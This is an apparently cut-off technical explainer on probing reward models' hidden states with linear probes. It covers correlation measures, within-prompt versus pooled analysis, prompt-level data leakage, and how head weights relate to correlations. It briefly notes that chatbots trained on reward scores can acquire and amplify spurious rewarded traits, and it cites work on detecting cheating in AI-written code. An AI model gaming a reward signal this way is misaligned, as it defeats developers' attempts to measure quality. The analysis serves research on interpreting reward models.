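# Linear probing of reward-model hidden states: what correlations with reward scores do and do not show

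## What does a reward model compute, and what are its hidden states?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward score. Developers train it on comparisons in which people, or another AI system, picked the better of two responses, so that the preferred response tends to get the higher score. They then use the scores to choose among a chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot. Reward models are a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

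*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a public reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The prompt asks what mitochondria do in a cell. One answer, a single sentence that correctly describes them as the cell's source of energy, scores 1.23. A longer answer that wrongly credits them with building proteins scores −0.92. The model ranks the correct answer higher, but that answer is also more concise, so we can't tell from the two scores alone whether the score depended on accuracy, concision or both. To find out, researchers look at what happens inside the model between the text and the score.

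### From text to a number

The software joins prompt and response into one text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers that the model stores for that token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to the one it received. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

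A hidden state is that running total at one layer and one token position. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a public reward model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A 300-token text therefore produces 9,600 hidden states, or about 39 million numbers, which the model reduces to a single score.

The reduction happens at the very end. An ordinary language model multiplies the last hidden state by a large matrix to get one number for every token in its vocabulary, and those numbers give the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the matrix and put a single weight vector w in its place. This is the reward head:

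r = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state after the last layer, at the last token of the response. Many models rescale this vector just before the head, in which case h is the rescaled vector. The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding the results, and b is a constant. The software change is small. For example, Skywork, the developer of the model that Nadaf studied, has users load it as a text classifier with one label.

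Suppose each hidden state had three numbers instead of 4,096, with w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = 0.4. A response whose last hidden state is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) scores 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0. Another, whose last hidden state is (1.0, −0.6, −0.75), scores 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.5. Huo and colleagues omit b from the formula, which doesn't change any ranking because b shifts every score by the same amount.

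The head is applied at the last token because these models process text from left to right. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the final position has access to the whole response. The head could also produce a number at every other position, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards those outputs in both training and use.

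Since h is a sum and the head is linear, one can split the score exactly into a contribution from each attention block and each MLP, as Nadaf does. However, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that adding a vector at layer 10 does not simply shift the final hidden state by that vector. Every later layer receives a different input and, because the layers are non-linear, adds something different from what it would have added before. Only the last step, from h to r, is linear, so a hidden state from layer 16 is much less directly related to the score than one from layer 32.

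### Training on pairs

The training data consist of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Developers connect scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It sets the probability that a person prefers the chosen response to

P = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. For the two toy scores, 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so e^(−1.5) is about 0.22 and P is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. For the two mitochondria answers, the difference is 2.15 and P is about 0.90.

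The training loss for a pair is −log P, which is about 0.20 when P is 0.82. If the labeler had preferred the response with the score of 0.5, P would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Training makes small adjustments to the model's weights to lower the average loss over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is accurate for the head. But developers usually adjust the layers below the head as well, so a reward model's hidden states differ from those of the language model it started from.

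The size of the weight update from a pair depends on 1 − P. That factor is 0.18 for the toy pair in the right order, 0.5 for a tie and 0.82 for the pair in the wrong order. The largest updates therefore come from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, and updates shrink as the model grows more confident in the right order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) less precisely attributes the largest updates to pairs with similar scores.

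The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shifts the scores so that responses written by the company's labelers average zero. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, which matters when comparing scores across prompts.

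In the same paper, OpenAI had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt; a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a reward score summarizes preferences on which people often differ. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time.

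The recipe has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter language model, by adding a linear predictor to the last hidden layer and training with the Bradley-Terry objective for one pass through the data. Its developers treat the score as a proxy for "quality", in their own quotation marks. That caution seems right, because the loss has no term for accuracy, helpfulness or any other named property. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the score represents whatever aspects of a response the annotators were using, on the responses they happened to see.

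### What the scores are for, and other kinds of reward model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Developers also use the scores to filter training data. In rejection sampling, they generate many responses and train a language model on those with high scores. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, explains that developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to keep training from raising the score while making responses worse in other ways.

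The textbook distinguishes the standard reward model from several relatives. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token, the probability that a solution will end in the correct answer. It is trained on whole solutions labelled "correct" or "incorrect", so it doesn't need pairs. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, typically as wrong (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), and needs a label for each step. If a maths solution reaches the right answer through a mistake in its third line, an outcome reward model can still score it well, but a process reward model should give that line a low score. Both put a small linear head on a language model's hidden states, so most methods for studying a standard reward model's hidden states also apply to them, with more positions to examine. Generative reward models are language models that write out a verdict in words, so they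 have no reward head and no single w to examine.

It matters what the score depends on, because best-of-n will select whatever raises it and reinforcement learning will teach the chatbot to produce it. If a trait unrelated to quality raises the score, the trained chatbot will acquire that trait, and Nadaf expects optimisation often to amplify it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, similarly complain that a developer cannot tell from a bare score whether a reward model reflects what people value or exploits accidental regularities in its training data. Tests on outputs catch the faults that someone has thought to test for, and a list of the internal quantities that rise and fall with the score might reveal others.

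### Features, probes and correlation

Here, a feature is a single number read from a hidden state. It can be one of the 4,096 coordinates, a projection, or one unit of a sparse autoencoder. A projection measures how far the hidden state extends along some direction; Nadaf, for instance, derives directions for verbosity and confidence from contrasting responses. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. Single coordinates are the easiest to obtain, but they are no more fundamental than projections onto other directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would change every coordinate's value without changing the model's behaviour.

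A linear probe uses all the coordinates at once. The researcher freezes the model, collects hidden states for many texts, and fits a linear regression or classifier that predicts some property from them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique and found that, in the networks it examined, linear classifiers separated the classes better at deeper layers. The property can be almost anything. *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to models that read computer code, mentions the number of lines in a program. In this report, the property is usually the reward score. Probing the last hidden state for the score reveals little, because the reward head is already a linear map from h to r. Probing earlier layers is more informative, because a linear map is not guaranteed to predict the score well from their hidden states.

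Huo and colleagues trained classifiers on the last-token hidden states of fixed reward models to predict human ratings of harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labeled responses for each property. For RM-Mistral-7B, the model in the mitochondria example, the two-way classifiers were right 74.5% of the time on correctness and 81.2% on verbosity. A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often it would be right if it gave every response the more common label. Some of the classifiers may have done this, since five of the reward models in the study reached exactly 90.9% on complexity, and a much smaller model matched RM-Mistral-7B's 74.5% on correctness.

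Probes for named properties need labels, and someone has to think of the property first. Correlating features with the score requires neither, since the model supplies both numbers itself. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Here is a small made-up case, with five responses to one prompt:

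| Response | Feature | Score | Feature minus its mean | Score minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 3 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| D | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The products add up to 4.5. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the feature and 2.5 for the score. To put the 4.5 on a fixed scale, we divide it by the square root of 10 × 2.5, which is 5, and get a correlation of 0.9. Multiplying the feature by 100 would leave the correlation at 0.9, because correlation doesn't depend on units. For the same reason, a feature that moves the score by five points can have the same correlation as one that moves it by a hundredth of a point.

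Correlation also measures only linear association. If the five scores had been 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0, the feature would still determine each score exactly, but the correlation would be zero.

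## How is the correlation measured across many sampled responses?

A real measurement replaces those five made-up responses with several thousand, written for many different prompts, and repeats the calculation for every coordinate of the hidden state. The example from here on has 500 prompts with 16 responses each, or 8,000 responses, and hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to detect cheating in AI-written code, reports the same number of coordinates for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers. Skywork offers a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, so the sizes are realistic, but the correlations in the example are invented.

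### The procedure

1. Choose 500 prompts like those the conclusion is supposed to cover, and remove duplicates.
2. Have a language model write 16 responses to each prompt, sampling at random so that they differ.
3. Run each prompt and response through the reward model. Record the reward score and, from the same run, the hidden state after layer 24 at the last token.
4. Set aside 100 prompts, with all 1,600 of their responses, for testing. Keep the other 400 prompts and 6,400 responses for fitting.
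5. Standardise each coordinate: subtract its mean over the fitting responses and divide by its standard deviation over the same responses. Use the same two numbers for the test responses.
6. Correlate each coordinate with the score, once over all responses pooled and once within prompts.
7. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the score from all 4,096 coordinates together.
8. Predict the scores of the test responses and compare the predictions with the real scores.

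The responses in step 2 have to differ because 16 near-copies contain hardly more information than one. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses per prompt at temperature 1, meaning they drew each token with the probability the language model gives it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, sampled 64.

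The last-token hidden states take little space to store. In the running example, one layer is about 33 million numbers, or 131 megabytes at four bytes each, and all 36 layers fit in less than 5 gigabytes. Nadaf's software therefore saves the last-token state after every layer. Saving the state at every token of a 300-token response would take 300 times as much space.

Reporting only the layer with the best result on the test prompts, out of 36, overstates how well that layer would do on new prompts. *LUMOS* (2026), which probes language models for whether an answer is correct, chooses the layer on a separate development set and then reports results on the test set. Another option is to report results for all the layers. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) does this by groups of layers, for probes that predict numerical scores included in a language model's input. R squared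 on the test examples was low in the first third of the layers and peaked above 0.85 in the last third.

### Which token to read

The hidden state is usually taken from the last token, since the reward head computes the score from that position. Fein and colleagues specify the last non-padding token. Software pads the shorter responses in each batch with dummy tokens, so a script that takes the final position may read a dummy token's state for most of the responses.

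The main alternative is to average over tokens. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), which estimates a language model's expected reward from its own hidden states, averages over the last ten. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used both methods in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, an early study of models trained on feedback. For feedback about sentiment, they read the activations only at the word that carried it, such as "great" or "awful". For feedback about helpfulness or toxicity, they averaged over all the tokens in the text, because the feedback might not depend on any single one.

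Averaging the hidden states over all tokens suits properties that run through a whole response, such as its tone. It dilutes anything that shows up at only one token, which contributes 1/300 of the mean in a 300-token response. The states of early tokens also cannot reflect anything that comes later. *hacktrace* describes a third option, which is to learn how much each token should count. One vector, w, gives each token with hidden state h a score w·h. A second vector, q, gives it a value q·h, and a softmax over the tokens turns these values into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the scores. This method is more flexible but has twice as many parameters to fit.

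Summing hidden states over tokens instead of averaging them is usually a mistake, because the sum tends to grow with the number of tokens, which makes every feature depend partly on response length. A coordinate may well correlate with the score at the last token but not in the average, or at layer 24 but not at layer 10, so any reported correlation should include its layer and token position.

### Fitting the probe

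Standardising has no effect on the individual correlations, which don't depend on units, but it does affect the ridge regression. Ridge regression chooses a constant a and a vector of coefficients v to minimise

Σ (r − a − v·z)² + λ‖v‖²

Here z is the standardised hidden state, r is the reward score, and the sum runs over the responses used to fit the probe. The second term penalises large coefficients by adding up the squares of all the coefficients and multiplying the total by λ, which the researcher chooses. Without standardising, a coordinate measured on a small scale would need a large coefficient to have much influence, and the penalty would suppress it just because of its scale.

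The penalty is needed because 4,096 coefficients fitted to 6,400 responses can match a good deal of noise (a later section covers how much). To choose λ, a researcher can fit the probe with several values of λ on some of the 400 fitting prompts and keep the value that best predicts the reward scores on the rest.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* compares ridge regression with seven small neural networks, which are more flexible probes, on hidden states from Qwen3-4B. The ridge predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with the target, and none of the networks' predictions had a higher correlation.

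### Pearson, Spearman and R squared

Pearson correlation measures how closely the feature and the score follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures how consistently the score rises with the feature, whether along a line or a curve. If the feature takes the values 1 to 5 and the scores are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, Spearman is 1 and Pearson is 0.93.

R squared is for predictions in the score's own units:

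R² = 1 − Σ (r − r̂)² / Σ (r − r̄)²

where r̂ is the predicted score and r̄ is the mean score. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every response the mean, and negative for anything worse.

Extreme values are the most common reason for Pearson and Spearman to disagree. Both are 0.9 for the five responses in the earlier table. If response E had a feature value of 50 instead of 5, it would still rank highest and Spearman would stay at 0.9, but Pearson would fall to 0.74. An extreme value can also produce a correlation when the other responses show no trend. Suppose responses A to D score 1, 2, 2 and 1, and response E has a feature value of 50 and a score of 5. Pearson is then 0.95 and Spearman 0.53. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites a 2020 finding that a single outlying translation system can distort the Pearson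 correlation between automatic and human evaluations. Plotting all 4,096 coordinates is impractical, but the ones for which the two measures differ a lot are worth plotting.

Pearson correlation can be high while R squared is low if the predictions have the wrong level or spread. Suppose a probe predicts 1.5, 2.5, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5 for the five responses in the table, each one point too high. Pearson and Spearman are both 1. The squared errors add up to 5 and the squared deviations of the scores add up to 2.5, so R squared is 1 − 5/2.5 = −1. The probe ranks the responses perfectly but estimates their scores less accurately than predicting the mean score for every response would. R squared equals the square of Pearson's r when a least-squares line is fitted and evaluated on the same responses, but the two can differ on new prompts.

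Probes can also rank differently by error than by correlation. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, the neural network with the smallest average error (0.117, against 0.124 for ridge regression) had a lower Pearson correlation than ridge regression, at 0.801.

### What preference pairs leave open

Computing any of these measures over all 8,000 responses at once can give completely different results from computing it prompt by prompt. This is partly because the training loss doesn't change when all the scores for one prompt shift by the same constant.

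To see why, take any reward model r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response, and define a second one by adding a number that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt, the difference in scores is

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The two models therefore have the same Bradley-Terry loss on every pair, whatever c(x) is. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a proposition. Ranking more than two responses per prompt doesn't distinguish the models either. The proof in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models directly on preferences, covers rankings of any length. Adding c(x) multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by the same factor, which cancels.

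Other kinds of training data do constrain c(x). Some developers train reward models to predict ratings, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4. The loss then penalises any gap between a prompt's mean score and its mean rating, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select data across prompts. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would also constrain the offsets, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory does not rule them out. But the standard recipe uses pairs that share a prompt.

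A standard reward model's average score on a prompt is fairly predictable in practice, although in principle it could be anything. Hasanaliyev and colleagues took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, maths and code, and averaged the scores of 32 responses to each. They then used ridge regression to predict those averages from the prompt alone, represented by an embedding (a summary vector of 1,024 numbers) from a separate model. For one reward model trained on pairs, R squared on held-out prompts was between 0.46 and 0.59, depending on which language model wrote the responses.

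They suggest that training on many prompts with few responses to each may push a reward model towards a single scale, but they call this speculation. Some of the predictability presumably reflects real differences in how well a language model handles different prompts. Either way, the prompt alone is quite informative about the score, so a coordinate that encodes only the prompt's topic can correlate with the score.

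### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

To separate the two sources of correlation, write f̄ for the average of a feature over the responses to a prompt and f̃ for one response's deviation from that average. Do the same for the score, so that f = f̄ + f̃ and r = r̄ + r̃. Multiplying out the covariance of f and r gives four terms. Two of them combine an average with a deviation, and these vanish because the deviations within each prompt add up to zero. That leaves

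Cov(f, r) = Cov(f̄, r̄) + Cov(f̃, r̃)

The first term is the covariance between prompts and the second is the covariance within them. Variances split in the same way.

Suppose that, for one coordinate in the running example, the prompt averages of the feature and the score each have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.9. Suppose also that the deviations of the feature and the score from their prompt averages each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.

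| | Between prompts | Within prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the feature | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Variance of the score | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Covariance | 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Correlation | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 / 5 = 0.72 |

The pooled correlation is 0.72, which most people would call strong. But among the 16 responses to any given prompt, the feature has no linear relation to the score and doesn't help predict which response will score higher. This could happen if the feature is high for requests for code and low for requests for poems, and the reward model tends to give higher scores to code.

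The pooled correlation of 0.72 also depends on the per-prompt offset c(x), which preference pairs do not determine. If c(x) is minus twice the prompt's average score, every prompt average changes sign, the deviations stay the same, and the pooled correlation becomes −0.72. If c(x) is instead random noise with a standard deviation of 4, unrelated to the feature, the pooled correlation drops to 0.35. All three versions of the reward model have the same training loss, rank the responses to each prompt in the same order, and give a within-prompt correlation of 0.

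Pooling can also hide a correlation within prompts. With the same variances, a correlation of −0.3 between prompts and 0.5 within them gives a pooled correlation of 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.14, where 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of variance between and within prompts. The pooled correlation is negative even though the feature rises with the score among responses to the same prompt.

Measured gaps between pooled and within-prompt correlations are smaller than the one in the table, but still large. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts with reference labels for the same responses. The pooled correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. These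 figures imply that the prompt averages contribute about 0.41 of the 0.47. The study compared a judge's scores with labels instead of hidden states, but the algebra is the same for any two quantities measured on several responses per prompt.

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have run into the same problem. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes a metric, included in a 2024 competition for automatic quality metrics, that scores a translation from the source text alone. It gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. Its pooled correlation with human ratings can still be positive because some passages are harder to translate than others.

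There are two common ways to compute a within-prompt correlation. Landesberg subtracts each prompt's averages and calculates one correlation over all the deviations, which gives more weight to prompts whose responses vary a lot. Fein and colleagues calculate a correlation for each prompt and average them, a method that *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on evaluating translation metrics, calls "group-by-item". This weights all prompts equally, including those whose 16 responses have nearly the same score and whose correlations are mostly noise. If all 16 scores are identical, the correlation is undefined and the researcher has to drop that prompt. Landesberg's method seems the safer default for the running example, but computing both is worthwhile because a large difference would suggest that a few prompts dominate the result.

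A probe fitted to raw scores in step 7 will largely learn to predict prompt averages, because most of the variance in scores is between prompts. To find out what distinguishes responses to the same prompt, a researcher should subtract each prompt's averages from both the hidden states and the scores before fitting the probe, and again before testing it.

### Choosing between them

Best-of-n sampling compares responses to a single prompt. Adding c(x), which depends only on the prompt, changes all n scores equally, so the same response is still chosen. A feature that varies only between prompts therefore can't affect the choice. In Landesberg's data, choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest captured just 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice, far less than a correlation of 0.47 might suggest. This was partly because the within-prompt correlation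 was weak and partly because GPT-5 gave identical scores to about two-thirds of the pairs.

Much the same holds for reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that r and r + c(x) lead to the same optimal language model when training includes the usual drift penalty. The result applies to the optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

A method can also fix the pooled correlation without fixing the within-prompt correlation, which is the one that affects selection. When Fein and colleagues tested an existing method for removing length bias, it cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation still averaged 0.116 in absolute value.

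A pooled correlation is the right measure when the decision compares responses to different prompts. The main example is filtering training data, where a developer scores a large collection of responses and keeps the top 30%. Here c(x) affects the outcome because it can move all the responses to a prompt above or below the cut. Landesberg adds that pooled measures can be appropriate for comparing whole models across many prompts.

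Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the offsets help with filtering. They scored four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top 30%. Selecting by raw scores from six reward models gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 separately generated responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models. The drop was largest for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on preference pairs. So the offsets contained information about quality, even though that model's training loss did not constrain them.

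In HelpSteer2, a later dataset than HelpSteer, the human ratings varied very little between prompts, but between 34% and 64% of the variance in the six models' scores was between prompts. A correlation with those scores pooled across prompts would mostly reflect something other than the raters' opinion of the responses. Fixed score thresholds also transfer badly between the datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2.

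A reward model can be better at ranking responses to the same prompt but worse at filtering responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models that differed only in whether the loss included each prompt's mean rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without the mean rating ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but when filtering across prompts it selected responses rated 0.118 points lower. The within-prompt correlation is the one to use for studying what a reward model's score depends on when it compares two answers to the same prompt, as in the mitochondria example.

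### Splitting by prompt

Step 4 keeps all the responses to a prompt on the same side of the split. Setting aside a random 20% of the 8,000 responses would be simpler, but for each test response, on average 12 of the 15 other responses to the same prompt would be in the fitting data. The probe could then do well on the test by recognising the prompt.

Attention carries information from the prompt into the states of all later tokens, so the last-token states of responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. A probe can therefore memorize each prompt's average score. Fitting a linear function that maps the average hidden state for each of the 500 prompts to that prompt's average score means solving 500 equations with 4,096 unknown coefficients, which almost always has a solution. In the worked example, prompt averages account for four-fifths of the variance in the score, so memorizing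 them could by itself produce an R squared approaching 0.8, or a Pearson correlation of about 0.89, on held-out responses to the same prompts. The memorized averages would not help the probe predict scores on new prompts.

One way to check for this leak is to assign each prompt a random number, use it as the score for all 16 responses, and refit the probe. The random numbers have no general pattern to learn, so R squared should be zero or below on new prompts. If R squared is high when the data are split by response, it can only come from the leak. Within-prompt correlation is less vulnerable because a probe that has only memorized a score for each prompt predicts the same score for every response to that prompt, but near-identical responses on both sides of the split can still inflate it.

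Duplicate prompts cause the same leak less obviously. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found only 509 distinct opening messages among the 519 prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set, ignoring capitalization and spacing, so they kept prompts with the same opening message in the same split. Fein and colleagues used separate pools of 293 prompts for fitting and 512 for testing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes many hidden states from each chain of reasoning. It divides the questions into five groups and tests each group with a probe fitted on the other four.

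In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) probed a process reward model for mathematics. They sampled 12,000 solution steps from each of several language models, standardised the activations at every layer, and fitted linear regressions to predict the reward, using five-sixths of the data for fitting and the rest for testing. R squared was already above 0.6 at the second layer for models that write out long chains of reasoning, but started near zero for ordinary mathematical models. Dontsov and colleagues interpret the early predictability as a sign that the reward model relies on superficial features of the reasoning, which may be right. However, their description of the split doesn't mention keeping the steps of each problem together. Long solutions have many steps, and if steps from the same problem were in both the fitting and test data, some of the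 early R squared could come from recognising the problem. Repeating the analysis with a split by problem would show whether it does.

Responses also need to be grouped by prompt when estimating how precise a correlation is. The 16 responses to a prompt share its offset, so they are not independent evidence about differences between prompts. Landesberg computes confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the result each time. Resampling individual responses instead would treat the running example's 8,000 responses as independent and usually make the interval for a pooled correlation too narrow.

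## What does a feature's correlation say about its weight in the score?

Suppose the procedure in the last section finds a coordinate whose within-prompt correlation with the reward score is 0.9. At the input to the reward head, anyone who has the model can check whether this coordinate also has a large weight, because the weights are the numbers in w.

### At the reward head

The score there is r = w·h + b, so a linear probe reveals nothing new. In the running example, each of the 6,400 fitting responses gives one equation in 4,097 unknowns (the 4,096 numbers in w, plus b). Unless some coordinates of h are exact linear combinations of others, least squares recovers w and b exactly, and R squared is 1 on the test prompts too. A slightly lower value would come from rounding, the ridge penalty, or a script that saved the hidden state before the final rescaling.

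If we replaced w with 4,096 random numbers, the scores would be useless, but a probe would still predict them with an R squared of 1. This perfect fit follows from the architecture, so it isn't evidence that the reward model learned anything in training.

The correlations of single coordinates are less trivial. Let Σ now stand for the covariance matrix of the hidden states instead of a sum. Its entry Σ_jk is the covariance between coordinates j and k, and Σ_jj is the variance of coordinate j. Since b is constant, the covariance between coordinate j and the score is

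Cov(h_j, r) = w₁Σ_j1 + w₂Σ_j2 + … = (Σw)_j

Expanding the variance of the score in the same way gives wᵀΣw. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

Corr(h_j, r) = (Σw)_j / (√Σ_jj · √(wᵀΣw))

Only one of the 4,096 terms in the numerator, w_jΣ_jj, contains coordinate j's own weight. Each of the other 4,095 is another coordinate's weight multiplied by that coordinate's covariance with coordinate j. The correlation therefore depends on both the model's weights and the covariance of the data, so it can change when the prompts change even though w stays the same. The formula holds for both pooled and within-prompt correlations, as long as Σ comes from the same kind of data as the correlation.

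### Two correlated features

An example with two features shows how far a feature's weight in the score can differ from its correlation with the score. The first feature might measure how many sources a response cites, and the second how technical its vocabulary is. Each has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9.

With w = (1, 0), the score depends only on citations, and technical vocabulary has a weight of zero. The covariances with the score are Σw = (1, 0.9) and the variance of the score is 1, so technical vocabulary still has a correlation of 0.9 with the score. Making a response's vocabulary more technical without changing its citations would not change the score.

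With w = (1, −0.9), the second covariance is 0.9 × 1 + 1 × (−0.9) = 0. Technical vocabulary now has no correlation with the score, so a researcher who ranked features by correlation would put it last. But raising it by one unit, with citations unchanged, lowers the score by 0.9, which is about two standard deviations, since the score's standard deviation is √0.19, or about 0.44.

An intermediate weight gives a correlation with the wrong sign:

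| Weights | Correlation of first feature with score | Correlation of second feature with score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| (1, −0.9) | 0.44 | 0.00 |

In the middle row, the second feature rises with the score across responses (0.68) even though the head subtracts it.

These correlations also depend on which responses are used. If citations and technical vocabulary were uncorrelated across the responses, the second feature's correlation with the score would fall from 0.90 to 0 in the first row and from 0 to −0.67 in the last.

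We can read the reward head's weights directly, so we don't need to infer them from correlations. But we do need to adjust them for scale, because a large weight on a coordinate that barely varies has little effect. Multiplying w_j by the standard deviation of coordinate j gives how many points the score changes when that coordinate alone increases by one standard deviation.

### Which of the two to interpret

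Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they fitted linear classifiers to brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two recording channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. The second channel gets as large a weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal. In another example, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label, the uninformative channel 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92.

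Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, and they call the covariances between the channels and the output a pattern. The pattern for a single output is proportional to Σw, the numerator in the correlation formula. They recommend interpreting the pattern, because a surgeon who used the filter to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

For a reward head, the advice often has to be reversed. A brain signal exists whether or not anyone fits a classifier to the recordings, but the head computes the reward score from the hidden state. The filter w shows what goes into that computation, while the pattern can mislead. This matters when reading tests of explanation methods. The second feature in the last row of the table is what statisticians call a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) rates methods higher for assigning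 such features no importance, and the methods based on patterns did well. Applied to w = (1, −0.9), a method that passed this test would assign no importance to a feature whose weight in the score is −0.9.

The distinction also matters when researchers try to remove information from a hidden state. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), removing the filter direction removes only the information that one detector uses, while removing the pattern direction removes all the linear information. For example, when w = (1, 0), removing the filter direction deletes the first feature but leaves the second, which still has a correlation of 0.9 with the original scores. Removing the pattern direction, (1, 0.9), leaves only the combination h₂ − 0.9h₁, whose covariance with the score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

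### Why fitted weights are unstable

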